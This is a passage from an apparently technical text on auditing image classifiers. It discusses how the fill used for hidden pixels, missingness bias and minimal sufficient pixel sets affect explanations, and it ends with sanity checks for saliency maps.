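In that case an auditor can edit the features instead. Neukirch and colleagues split ConvNeXt's features for a picture of an indigo bunting into groups that seemed to correspond to the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches. They reduced one group to a quarter of its strength, rebuilt the picture from the same starting noise with and without the change, and mapped the difference. This shows what the group looks like. To find out whether the group matters to the classification, the auditor also has to run the edited features through the rest of the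 classifier and see whether the label's score falls.

Fong and colleagues applied their fixed-area mask to the 528 feature maps in one layer of GoogLeNet to find the smallest number of maps that kept the original score. In one example, 25 were enough. They then rebuilt one image from all the maps and another from only the maps that the mask had kept. Anything that appears only in the first image is encoded in the layer but isn't needed to keep the original score.

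However, the model can do without that feature map only as long as the other maps remain. Editing the features can fail to reveal that the model uses the grass in the fox photograph, just as hiding only the grass does, so an auditor should repeat the test after removing the features of the face.

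## Choosing what replaces the hidden pixels

A convolutional network needs a number at every pixel position, so nobody can show it a photograph with a hole in it. Every method that hides pixels has to put something in their place. If $m$ is the mask, with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, and $b$ is the fill, the classifier receives

$$x_{m,b} = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot b$$

Whether the visible pixels are sufficient depends on the fill $b$ as well as on the pixels themselves, so "sufficient" always means "sufficient against this fill". Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, guarantee the sets that ReX finds only "against the provided baseline". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that researchers do not agree on the best way to erase information from an image.

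### What each fill leaves behind

Setting hidden pixels to zero can produce two different colours, because programs usually subtract the average colour of the training images before a photograph enters the network. A zero inserted before that step is black, while one inserted after it, as in ReX, is the average colour, which is a mid-grey for ImageNet. Either way, a flat colour erases everything about the hidden region except its outline. It can also hide nothing, as when a black patch covers the black border of a brain scan.

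Filling each region with its own average colour makes a less jarring image but hides less information from the classifier. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight colouring schemes and found this one the least effective at hiding information, especially when the photograph was divided into many small regions. If every region were a single pixel, this fill would reproduce the photograph exactly.

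A blur keeps colours and the rough layout. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) blurred 2,000 photographs completely, and the average score for the correct label was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

A patch from another photograph removes the original content and has natural texture, but it also introduces new evidence. Replacing the grass around the fox with snow might lower the fox score because the grass is gone or because the snow supports "wolf". Averaging the score over many different patches reduces this problem but requires one run per patch. Instead of pasting patches, *DEPICT* (Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues, 2024) shuffles one concept among the image captions of a whole dataset, generates new images from the captions with a diffusion model, and measures how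 much the classifier's performance falls. This avoids visible seams, but it measures how much the concept matters across the dataset, not in a single photograph.

The last option is an inpainter, a generative model that paints plausible content into a gap. Agarwal and Nguyen compared one with three simpler fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They cut out each bird along its outline, filled the gap and counted how often a classifier still gave the correct label:

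| What fills the bird's outline | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted content | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

A low figure does not prove that a fill removes the bird cleanly. Noise has the lowest figure, but that may be because it confuses the classifier. A perfect fill would not necessarily score zero either, since a classifier can sometimes guess a waterbird from the water around it.

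Inpainting works best for small gaps. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and used the inpainter to fill in the whole background, it produced scenery containing feathers and beaks. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a more recent generator, to replace parts of an image with content that fits the label the classifier ranks second. It replaces at most half the image, because beyond that the generator often adds another object. A sufficient set may cover only 3% of a photograph, so the generator would have to fill in the other 97%. Generated fills are therefore better suited to testing whether a small region, such as a ruler, is necessary.

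Even in a small gap, the generator may put back what the mask removed. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) gives the example of a dog's snout, the most likely content for a gap in the middle of a dog's face. The generator could also restore a spurious cue. If it has learned to put snow behind wolves, it might fill the gap with snow again, and the score would not change even if the classifier relied on the snow. An auditor should look at the filled picture before interpreting the score.

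| Fill | What remains of the hidden content | What is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Black | outline | flat areas with hard edges |
| Average colour | outline | flat areas, usually with weaker edges |
| Blur | colours and layout, sometimes enough for the label | missing detail |
| Another photograph | outline, if the patch follows it | seams and misplaced objects |
| Generated content | whatever the generator redraws | little in small gaps, a lot in large ones |

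### Two opposite errors

Filling the hidden pixels with a blur can make the background look unnecessary. The SEAMS composite has this risk because the grass around the fox remains as a soft green area. With the original fill, the body scored only 0.40 without the grass, but with a blur it might score 0.90. The search would then return only the body, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on the grass.

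A flat fill can lead to the opposite mistake. If the auditor cuts out the whole fox and paints the gap grey, a grey shape with two pointed ears and a bushy tail remains on the grass. If the classifier still labels the image "fox", the auditor may conclude that it relies on the grass when it actually recognised the silhouette. Balasubramanian and Feizi show that the shape of a mask can reveal the class and so distort estimates of what a model relies on. The grey birds fit this explanation, but the classifier recognised far fewer of the noise-filled birds, which had the same outlines, so the outline cannot fully explain the results.

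The auditor can easily check whether the classifier relies on the silhouette, either by enlarging the mask to a plain rectangle that no longer follows the animal's outline or by placing the grey silhouette on an unrelated background. If the classifier labels the silhouette "fox" on the new background too, the grass was not responsible for the label.

### Missingness bias

Some fills also push the classifier towards particular labels, an effect that *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) named missingness bias. The researchers blacked out random patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. With a quarter of each photograph missing, ResNet-50's wrong answers were already largely unrelated to the original ones. With half missing, its answers shifted towards a few unrelated labels, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Filling the patches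 with the average colour or random colours gave similar results, and a blur reduced the bias without removing it.

The pattern of the holes matters as well as their colour. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that ResNet-50's accuracy fell faster when they removed patches at random than when they removed the most important ones first. Important patches tend to lie together, while randomly removed ones are scattered and form a grid that looks like a maze or crossword. This is a particular problem for LIME, which hides scattered patches. Agarwal and Nguyen found that about 20% of LIME's greyed-out test images were labelled "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom).

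Vision transformers do not need a fill, because a program can delete the tokens of the hidden patches and process the rest. Jain and colleagues found that ViT-S then mostly kept its label or gave a related one. Blacking out pixels also affected ViT-S much less than ResNet-50, but deleting tokens worked better. The remaining tokens still carry their positions, which partly reveal the rough shape of the gap.

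Transformers are not immune, however. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a transformer that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor" but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas, with the tumour still visible. The two findings are compatible, because Sridhar and colleagues filled the pixels instead of deleting tokens and used a medical classifier in place of an ImageNet one. In their measure of the bias, $P$ is the share of images that receive each label before masking and $Q$ the share afterwards:

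$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_c Q_c \ln\frac{Q_c}{P_c}$$

If a classifier labels half the scans "healthy" before masking and 90% afterwards, the bias is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. The bias can be zero even when masking changes individual predictions, for example if ten scans switch from "tumor" to "healthy" and ten others switch the opposite way. Some of the shift towards "healthy" may be legitimate, because a scan whose tumour lies under the mask does look healthy. But Sridhar and colleagues still found the shift when they left the central patches, where tumours are most likely, uncovered.

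Remedies for missingness bias differ in how much they change the model. Balasubramanian and Feizi keep the weights of a convolutional network but reapply the mask at every layer. They fill a narrow strip along the mask's edge with averages of the visible neighbours to avoid a sharp border. With this method, ResNet-50 kept an accuracy above 70% with half the image patches removed. The method requires access to the network's layers. Retraining the classifier on masked images also helps, but the auditor then explains a different model from the one in use.

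Sridhar and colleagues instead add a small correction, MCal, that replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are fitted so that masked images keep the labels they had before masking. MCal reduced the bias with much less computation than retraining. But an auditor should apply it with care, because the fitting favors the original label even if the mask has hidden all the evidence for it. The resulting explanation describes the classifier and the correction together.

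### Does an answer on a mostly blank image count?

Missingness bias is the main support for a broader objection, that a classifier's answer on an out-of-distribution image is weak evidence of how it would answer on a photograph. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a score of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered the score to 0.391, but greying out the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the background matters more than the car. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes more generally that removing pixels lowers a score both by removing information and by making the image unnatural, and the two effects can't be told apart from the score alone.

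Defenders of masking reply that objects are often partly covered in ordinary images. Chockler and colleagues point out that an object in front of a cat's ear does not change the pixels that show its eye, so the covered picture is still a valid image. This argument is persuasive when a person is standing in front of a bus, but less so when grey replaces 97% of the photograph.

Kelly and colleagues concede that nearly every picture ReX tests is out of distribution. They answer that the models still classify these pictures sensibly, and that ReX's sets almost always lie within or overlap the outline a person would draw around the object. This agreement with human outlines makes the sets plausible but not necessarily faithful, as with the overlap between DD-CAM's pictures and the radiologists' boxes.

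When grey replaces the hidden pixels, a label that survives is easier to interpret than one that disappears. Suppose a classifier still labels a photograph "fox" when all but 3% of its pixels are grey. Grey tends to push classifiers towards "maze" or "jigsaw puzzle", so it is unlikely to be the reason for "fox". The remaining pixels are enough for the model to predict "fox" on this background, even if it uses other pixels in the full photograph. If the label disappears, the cause could be either the missing pixels or the strange fill. Claims that a pixel is necessary, or that a set is minimal, therefore depend more on the fill than the claim that a set is sufficient.

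This defence fails when the fill favours the label. If a brain-scan classifier labels a completely black image "healthy", almost any set of pixels will be sufficient for "healthy". Running the classifier once on the fill alone reveals the problem.

Architectures also differ in how well they tolerate blank fills, as the comparison of ResNet-50 and ViT-S shows. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the size of a sufficient set indicates how well a model handles partly blanked images. If so, one model may have smaller sets than another because grey fill affects it less, not because it needs less evidence.

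### Changing only the fill

Jain and colleagues tested how much the fill affects LIME by making explanations with eight colours, including ordinary choices such as black and white and an unusual one, pure red. For each pair of colours, they compared the patches that LIME ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little better than random ones. Two random sets of 20 patches from a grid of 196 would share about two. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME's maps also change with the random seed, so anyone comparing two fills should use the same seed for both.

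The problem extends to learned masks. Jain and colleagues used Fong and Vedaldi's deletion method, with a black fill, to optimise masks for ResNet-50, then blacked out the patches that the masks ranked highest. The predicted label changed no faster than when they blacked out random patches. Since the test used the same black fill, either the masks were poor or the test could not distinguish good masks from poor ones.

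Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, kept the heatmaps fixed and changed only the fill used to test them. Their classifier was a transformer for breast MRI scans. The numbers are average confidences in the deletion test, so lower is better:

| How they hid the patches | Random order | Best heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 |
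| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Blocking attention to the patch | 0.512 | 0.336 |

When the hidden pixels were filled with black, the best heatmap was hardly better than a random order. It was much better when they were filled with the darkest value in the scan itself. The difference is probably because the "black" in this experiment was far darker than anything in the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues also report that the ranking of heatmap methods changed with the fill, but the two leading methods were so close that their order means little.

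*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) compares six fills for a method that scores whole shapes instead of pixels. The photograph's average colour gave the best insertion score (0.882) and black the worst (0.786). On the deletion test, white came first and the average colour fifth. The paper describes the method as robust to the fill, but it scores each explanation with the same fill used to make it, so these numbers cannot show how much the explanations themselves changed.

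### Using two unlike fills

Each fill can mislead in a different way, so an auditor should repeat the check with at least two unlike fills and report every result. Black and grey are too similar, because both leave a flat area with a visible outline. A flat colour and a blur work better together, because the flat colour removes the hidden colours and the blur softens the outline. For a small region, generated content can replace the blur. The report should give the exact colour or blur radius and the classifier's output for the fill alone.

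Testing a finished set against a second fill takes one run. Repeating the whole search with the second fill takes longer, but it can find sets that the first fill concealed. Suppose the fox's face keeps the label on both grey and blur, while its body keeps it only on blur. The face result then doesn't depend on which of the two fills the auditor chose. The body result means that something in the blurred surroundings is helping, and restoring the grass and the sky one at a time on the grey background would show which.

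## What minimal images have shown about real classifiers

Researchers have run these searches and masks on thousands of ordinary photographs, mostly to learn whether standard classifiers recognise objects by the parts a person would use. Early results were reassuring, but later ones were less so, and they conflict on basic points, such as whether the pixels that preserve the classifier's label lie on the object.

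### Eyes and feet

While looking through their deletion masks, Fong and Vedaldi noticed that GoogLeNet seemed to depend more on animals' faces than on their feet. They tested this on 3,558 ImageNet photographs of 76 kinds of animal, using existing annotations of the positions of visible eyes and feet. They averaged the mask over a 5-by-5-pixel window around each position. A low average means the mask blurs that part of the animal to make the network lose the label.

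The average was lower at the eyes than at the feet for all 76 kinds of animal. The value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison. In their *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, Fong and Vedaldi give the same ratio for groups of animals: 4.03 for small mammals, 3.70 for dogs, 2.53 for large mammals, and 1.96 for amphibians and reptiles.

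Some of this difference may come from the method. The mask starts as a blurred circle in the middle of the photograph, and feet tend to be near the bottom. The smoothness penalty favours one compact region, which can cover two eyes more easily than four feet. Measuring the mask at points on the back or flank would have helped rule this out. Deletion masks also cannot show that the face alone is enough to keep the label.

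Fong and colleagues later used preservation masks to study which parts of an image are enough to keep VGG16's score. The whole animal or a distinctive part, such as a dog's nose, was usually enough. With only 5% of the picture visible, the mask for an elephant showed a tusk. Fong and colleagues drew their general conclusion from looking at examples and did not count how often it held.

### Labels from 5% of the pixels

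The most troubling results come from Carter and colleagues, in the paper that introduced Batched Gradient SIS. They began with CIFAR-10, whose photographs have only 1,024 pixels and ten possible labels. For each photograph they ran the slower backward selection, kept the 5% of pixels that survived longest (about 51) and replaced the rest with the average colour. They then measured accuracy in five ways:

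| Images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |
| Selected 5%, same network | 92.48% | 94.76% | 93.27% |
| Random 5%, same network | 9.98% | 10.08% | 10.02% |
| Selected 5%, new network trained on such images | 92.49% | 94.96% | 92.60% |
| Random 5%, new network trained on such images | 50.25% | 51.27% | 53.66% |

Backward selection searches for pixels that preserve the network's original answer, so most correct answers should remain correct. This makes the second row less surprising. On average, the networks were one to four percentage points more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images.

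Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a label in pixels that mean nothing to a person. To check whether the pixels were meaningless to people, they asked four volunteers to classify 100 of the photographs. The volunteers got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% right on full images. The results don't compare people and networks fairly, because the search chose the pixels for the networks, but they do show that the remaining pixels rarely depict a recognisable part of the object.

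Overconfidence explains little of why such small parts of an image can pass a 0.99 confidence threshold in ResNet18 and ResNet20. Carter and colleagues tested this by rescaling the logits to give more realistic probabilities. The average sufficient set grew only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image for ResNet18, and from 2.4% to 2.9% for ResNet20.

### What the retrained networks learned

Carter and colleagues take the fourth row of the table as proof that the selected pixels contain real patterns in the dataset, because a network trained only on those pixels can label new images. Another possible explanation is that the pixels' positions reveal the first network's prediction, since the search used that prediction to choose them. If the search tended to leave pixels along the top for "ship" and in the middle for "frog", a new network could learn the labels from the positions alone.

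A result in their supplement fits this explanation better. ResNet20 reached 92.52% accuracy when trained on full images and 94.88% when trained on the 5% pixel subsets that ResNet18 had selected. Removing 95% of the pixels cannot add information about the object, so the extra accuracy most likely came from the pixel choices of ResNet18, the stronger network. VGG16 also reached 94.88% on ResNet18's subsets, while all three networks scored about 92.5% on ResNet20's. Accuracy therefore depended on which network had chosen the pixels and hardly at all on which one was trained on them. Painting every remaining pixel white before retraining would show how well the class can be predicted from pixel positions alone.

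The random subsets do not have this problem. Classifiers reached 50% accuracy from 51 random pixels, five times chance, which is clearer evidence that CIFAR-10 labels depend on simple regularities, probably in the colours.

The selected pixels are also specific to one trained network. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. ResNet20 reached 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. An auditor therefore has to repeat the search if a developer retrains a product, even if the design and training data have not changed.

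Carter and colleagues recommend two partial remedies: averaging the outputs of several networks, and blanking a random fifth of the pixels during both training and use. Both increase the size of the sufficient sets. Averaging presumably does so because the pixels must then be sufficient for networks that rely on different patterns. With blanking, ResNet18 lost one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary test images but gained five on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones.

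### Plates, bamboo and borders

Carter and colleagues used the faster gradient search on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs. On average, 9.1% of a photograph was enough for a score of 0.9. Averages for individual labels ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" (a tall fur hat) to 40.0% for "English foxhound".

In a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light and a street sign, they were in the sky. Across 1,000 photographs, the sufficient pixels clustered near the borders, although objects in ImageNet are often near the centre. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

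The pictures do not fully support that conclusion. The bamboo alone may be enough to keep the label "giant panda", but the panda alone may be enough too, and finding one sufficient set of pixels does not show which of them the network uses in the full photograph. A pixel near the border can also belong to the object if the object fills the frame. The paper does not report how many of the pixels fall outside the objects.

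The retraining experiment is also less striking on ImageNet. Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy when trained and tested on a selected 10% of the pixels, and 64.5% when trained and tested on a random 10%. A random tenth of 89,401 pixels probably still gives a grainy view of the whole scene, so good accuracy on so few pixels need not come from meaningless patterns. Without retraining, the network scored only 0.75% on the random pixels, so an ordinary classifier can do very badly on such images even when they contain plenty of information.

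The results also vary by network. Without retraining, Inception v3's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.9% on its selected tenth of each image's pixels, while ResNet50's fell from 76.1% to 45.1%. Carter and colleagues suggest that vision transformers also overinterpret images, but they give only one example.

### Fifteen models compared

Kelly and colleagues asked whether different classifiers need different amounts of the same photograph to classify it. They ran ReX on 15 models from five families, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the same settings and random seed for every model. EVA is a family of very large vision transformers, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional design that borrows features from transformers. The accuracies come from the 500 photographs with public labels.

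| Family (three models each) | Average sufficient set, share of image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

EVA Giant, with a billion weights, needed 5.4% of the image on average, and Inception-ResNet V2 needed 25%. Kelly and colleagues call the large models "myopic" and suggest that very small pixel sets may be a sign of overfitting. The evidence for overfitting is thin, because the models with the smallest sets are among the most accurate of those compared, and a model may have small sets simply because blanking out the rest of the image has little effect on it.

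The pixel sets also differed in location. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets as twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the sets' sizes, so 1 means the sets are identical. The average overlap between pairs of the best models from the five families ranged from 0.14 (EVA Giant and Inception V4) to 0.30 (ConvNeXt and ViT Large).

The models' sets overlap little partly because they differ in size. If one set covers 5.4% of the image and another covers 23%, their overlap cannot exceed 0.38, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. But EVA Giant and ConvNeXt have sets of similar size and overlapped by only 0.29. ReX reported only one set per photograph, though, so both models might be able to use either region.

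One of the photographs shows a grey fox, which the best model of every family labelled "hyena". The sufficient sets covered the middle and rear of the body, and none included the black-striped tail that helps people recognise the animal. The models may still respond to the tail, because a search for pixels that keep the label "hyena" would tend to leave out evidence for "fox".

Differences between model families also depend on the models tested. Using the same tool, Chockler and colleagues found much larger sets for a vision transformer than for ResNet50, while Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for ResNet152 than for ViT Large. The networks differed in depth and training, so neither result supports a general claim that transformers need more or less of an image than convolutional networks do.

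### Transformers and convolutional networks

Counting many sufficient sets per photograph gives a more informative comparison. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches. They used beam search to find sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original score when the other patches were blurred. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller sets that kept at least half the original score.

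| Type of network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller sets with at least half the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 and the original ResNet50 | 6.8–6.9 | 7.2–7.3 | 297–330 |
| ResNet50 with newer training | 9.5–11.0 | 5.9–6.4 | 332–592 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Transformers | 7.2–9.0 | 7.5–8.8 | 2,408–7,268 |
| Transformers taught by a convolutional network | 10.1–12.6 | 5.5–5.9 | 254–468 |

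A high number in the last column means that the score declines gradually as patches are removed, which Jiang and colleagues call compositional behaviour. Ordinary convolutional networks are more disjunctive, meaning that they lose most of the score when a few patches are removed, but often have another set of patches that keeps the label. The fox example fits this second pattern, since removing either the body or the grass takes the score below half of the original 0.95.

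ConvNeXt is convolutional but behaves like a transformer in this respect, so the difference is not simply between attention and convolution. Jiang and colleagues traced much of it to normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, rescales each feature separately, while the layer normalisation in transformers rescales a whole group of features together. They trained two versions of ConvNeXt that differed only in this step. Both had an average of 9.3 sufficient sets with about 6.5 patches each, but the number of smaller sets fell from 3,090 with layer normalisation to 673 with batch normalisation. The equal sizes matter because a larger set contains far more smaller ones, which alone could have inflated the transformers' counts.

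Teaching a transformer to imitate a convolutional network had a similar effect. DeiT-S, a small transformer, went from 2,408 smaller sets to 468.

Jiang and colleagues also made heatmaps for one network and revealed pixels to another in the order the heatmap ranked them. On a scale from 0 for a fully blurred picture to 1 for the original photograph, the newer types of network averaged about 0.8 on each other's heatmaps. Heatmaps made for the older convolutional networks worked well for every type, but those made for ConvNeXt worked much worse for the older networks. Evidence transferred far better here than in the CIFAR-10 experiment, probably because the heatmaps marked coarse regions on a blurred photograph rather than scattered pixels on a flat colour.

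### Minimal images for people

The volunteers in the CIFAR-10 experiment saw only pixels that a search had chosen for networks. Carrasco, Hogan and Pérez (2020), in *Laconic Image Classification*, had people make their own minimal images. The study used 300 ImageNet photographs with 20 broad labels such as "dog" and "insect". For four networks, a program reduced the colours, the resolution or the visible area until any further step would lose the correct label. People started with almost nothing and added information until they could name the object. The researchers measured information by the size of the compressed image file.

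The best network, SeNetResNet50, needed 2% to 6% of the original information. People needed 54% to 59% as much as this network when the colours or the resolution were reduced, but 143% as much when the image was cropped. Carrasco and colleagues see this as support for earlier findings that such networks favour texture, which survives in a small sharp crop but not at low resolution. But people had to build their crops outwards from the central pixel, wherever the object was, so the study probably overstates how much of a cropped image they needed.

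When the minimal images were swapped, people correctly named between 74% and 93% of the networks' images, depending on the network and the type of reduction, while SeNetResNet50 correctly named only 29% to 42% of the people's. On SeNetResNet50's minimal crops, the other three networks scored below 4% and people scored 76%. The human figures are somewhat inflated because Carrasco and colleagues discarded sessions in which a person got fewer than about 75% right.

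Even so, 76% is much higher than the 19.2% in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Unlike 51 scattered pixels, a connected crop often shows a recognisable piece of an animal. Whether a minimal image looks like nonsense therefore depends on what the search is allowed to remove as well as on what the network has learned.

Human recognition can also fail suddenly. Carrasco and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped ten images to the smallest regions that people could still recognise. A small further change to such a region could make recognition drop sharply. The networks in that experiment could not accurately recognise the smallest regions that people could.

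### On the object or outside it?

Carter and colleagues report that Inception v3's sufficient pixels are concentrated outside the object, while Kelly and colleagues state that ReX's sets are almost always inside a human-drawn outline or overlap it. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a set counts as overlapping if even one of its pixels is inside the outline.

Chockler and colleagues measured the share of ReX's pixels that fell inside the object outlines in two collections of photographs. For three networks, the averages were between 53% and 64%, so more than a third of the pixels were in the background. The share inside the outlines was still well above chance. KernelSHAP, a heatmap method, needed over half of the picture to restore the label, and only 16% to 25% of the pixels in its sets were inside the outlines, which is probably close to what random pixels would give.

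A real difference remains, and the experiments differ in several ways that could explain it. The table also includes the CIFAR-10 experiment on errors, the source of the other conflict.

| | Carter and colleagues, ImageNet | Carter and colleagues, errors on CIFAR-10 | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | batches of 100 pixels, by gradient | single pixels | rectangles, then ranked pixels |
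| Stopping rule | score of 0.9 | fixed score, at several levels | top label returns |
| Fill | average colour | average colour | zero after preprocessing |
| Models | mainly Inception v3 | ResNet20, ResNet18, VGG16 | 15 larger models |
| Images | those with a score of at least 0.9 | those that reach the chosen score | random ImageNet photographs |

The fill is an unlikely cause, because zero after preprocessing is usually the average colour or a similar grey. The search is the most likely cause, because ReX keeps dividing rectangles that preserve the label, which favours compact regions. Pixels scattered along a border might together be enough to preserve the label, but ReX could easily miss them if no small combination of rectangles contained them all. The smooth masks of Fong and colleagues rule out such scattered sets.

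Switching to the gradient search on the same CIFAR-10 networks moved the pixels towards the edges. This is the only comparison that separates the effect of the search from the other causes. None of these studies ran the gradient search and ReX on the same ImageNet network with the same stopping rule.

Inception v3 appears in both papers. A score of 0.9 took 9.1% of the image in one, while restoring the top label with ReX took 23.9% in the other. Any set that scores 0.9 also has the top label, so ReX's sets should have been smaller. The comparison is rough because the photographs and trained weights differed, but the gap suggests that ReX's sets for this network are far from the smallest possible. Even when a ReX set lies on the object, scattered background pixels might therefore also be enough.

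### Do errors need fewer pixels or more?

Carter and colleagues found that sufficient sets were smaller for misclassified CIFAR-10 images than for correctly classified ones, at every threshold and for all three networks. The same was true of corrupted images. They take this as a sign that overinterpretation causes real mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNet, where the sets for wrong labels were larger for all 15 models, by 2.6 percentage points of the image after allowing for differences between models.

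The stopping rules may account for much of this. A fixed threshold excludes every image whose label scores below it, so the errors that Carter and colleagues examined were confident ones. Kelly and colleagues included all errors, and in many of those the top labels probably had similar scores. If a model gives "hyena" 0.35 and "grey fox" 0.30, hiding a little of the evidence for "hyena" can change the top label, so the search has to keep more of the image. Their analysis did not adjust for the original score, so the larger sets they found might reflect low confidence rather than error.

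Low confidence cannot explain the result on CIFAR-10, however. The misclassified images there had lower scores than the correctly classified ones, which should have made their sets larger, but their sets were smaller. The two studies also used different search methods, networks and images, and neither varied these one at a time. A direct test would match one network's correct and incorrect labels by score and apply both stopping rules to each.

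Kelly and colleagues suggest using the size of the set as a warning sign, by comparing each new image with earlier ones that the classifier got right or wrong. An unusually large set would be suspicious with their method, but an unusually small one would be suspicious with the method of Carter and colleagues. Anyone who wants such a warning therefore first has to check, on labelled images, whether large or small sets accompany errors for the particular classifier and search in use.

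## Testing whether the picture matches the model

Researchers can't score heatmaps against known answers, as they can score classifiers against labelled photographs, because nobody knows in advance which pixels an ordinary classifier uses. Instead, they test heatmaps indirectly by scrambling the network, removing pixels, comparing the heatmap with the object's outline, or building a special case in which they do know which pixels the classifier uses. A heatmap can do well on one test and badly on another, so an auditor needs to know what each test measures.

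### Scrambling the network

If a heatmap stays the same after someone erases what the network has learned, it can't explain that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and made a new heatmap after each step. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

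The input gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Its crisp pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sudden changes in brightness without using a network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later reported, from only ten images, that every method that does not modify the gradients during the backward pass responds to the weights.

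In Integrated Gradients maps, a bird's outline remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled several blocks of layers, but the correlation between the old and new values, with their signs kept, fell to zero almost immediately. Both findings follow from the method's formula, which multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. For example, if four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 200 and 200, the baseline is black, and the slopes are random values of 0.3, −0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, the map's values are 0, 0, −40 and 80. The slopes are meaningless, but the dark pixels always get zero, so the bright shape still shows. Someone who looked only at the absolute values could mistake that shape for evidence about the network.

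In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so the correct map for a trained network may look like the map for a random one. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair by whichever photograph came from a fixed group of five classes. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the photograph that determined the label when the network was trained, but highlighted both photographs when it was random.

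These examples show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the weights, but they are less reassuring for an auditor, who has to explain a particular classifier on particular images. If the map for that classifier looks the same after scrambling, the auditor can't learn anything about the training from it, whether the method or the task is the cause. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from poor ones, since both methods passed on their tasks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* likewise treats passing the check as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet.

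Scrambling is also a poor way to rank the methods that pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise gets an almost perfect score. Researchers often compare the maps before and after scrambling, $A$ and $B$, with a similarity index that includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

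where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so the index is close to zero and the "explanation" appears to respond strongly to the weights.

A faithful map may rightly stay partly the same when a network's later layers are scrambled. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, scrambling the later layers cannot make the network respond to it, so the lake should stay dark in the map. Some networks also have connections that carry numbers past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of one such network, ResNet-34, its logits still correlated with the original ones. They also found that Guided Backpropagation, which does badly in scrambling tests, clearly outperformed the input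 gradient and Integrated Gradients when they blurred the highlighted regions and measured how far the score fell.

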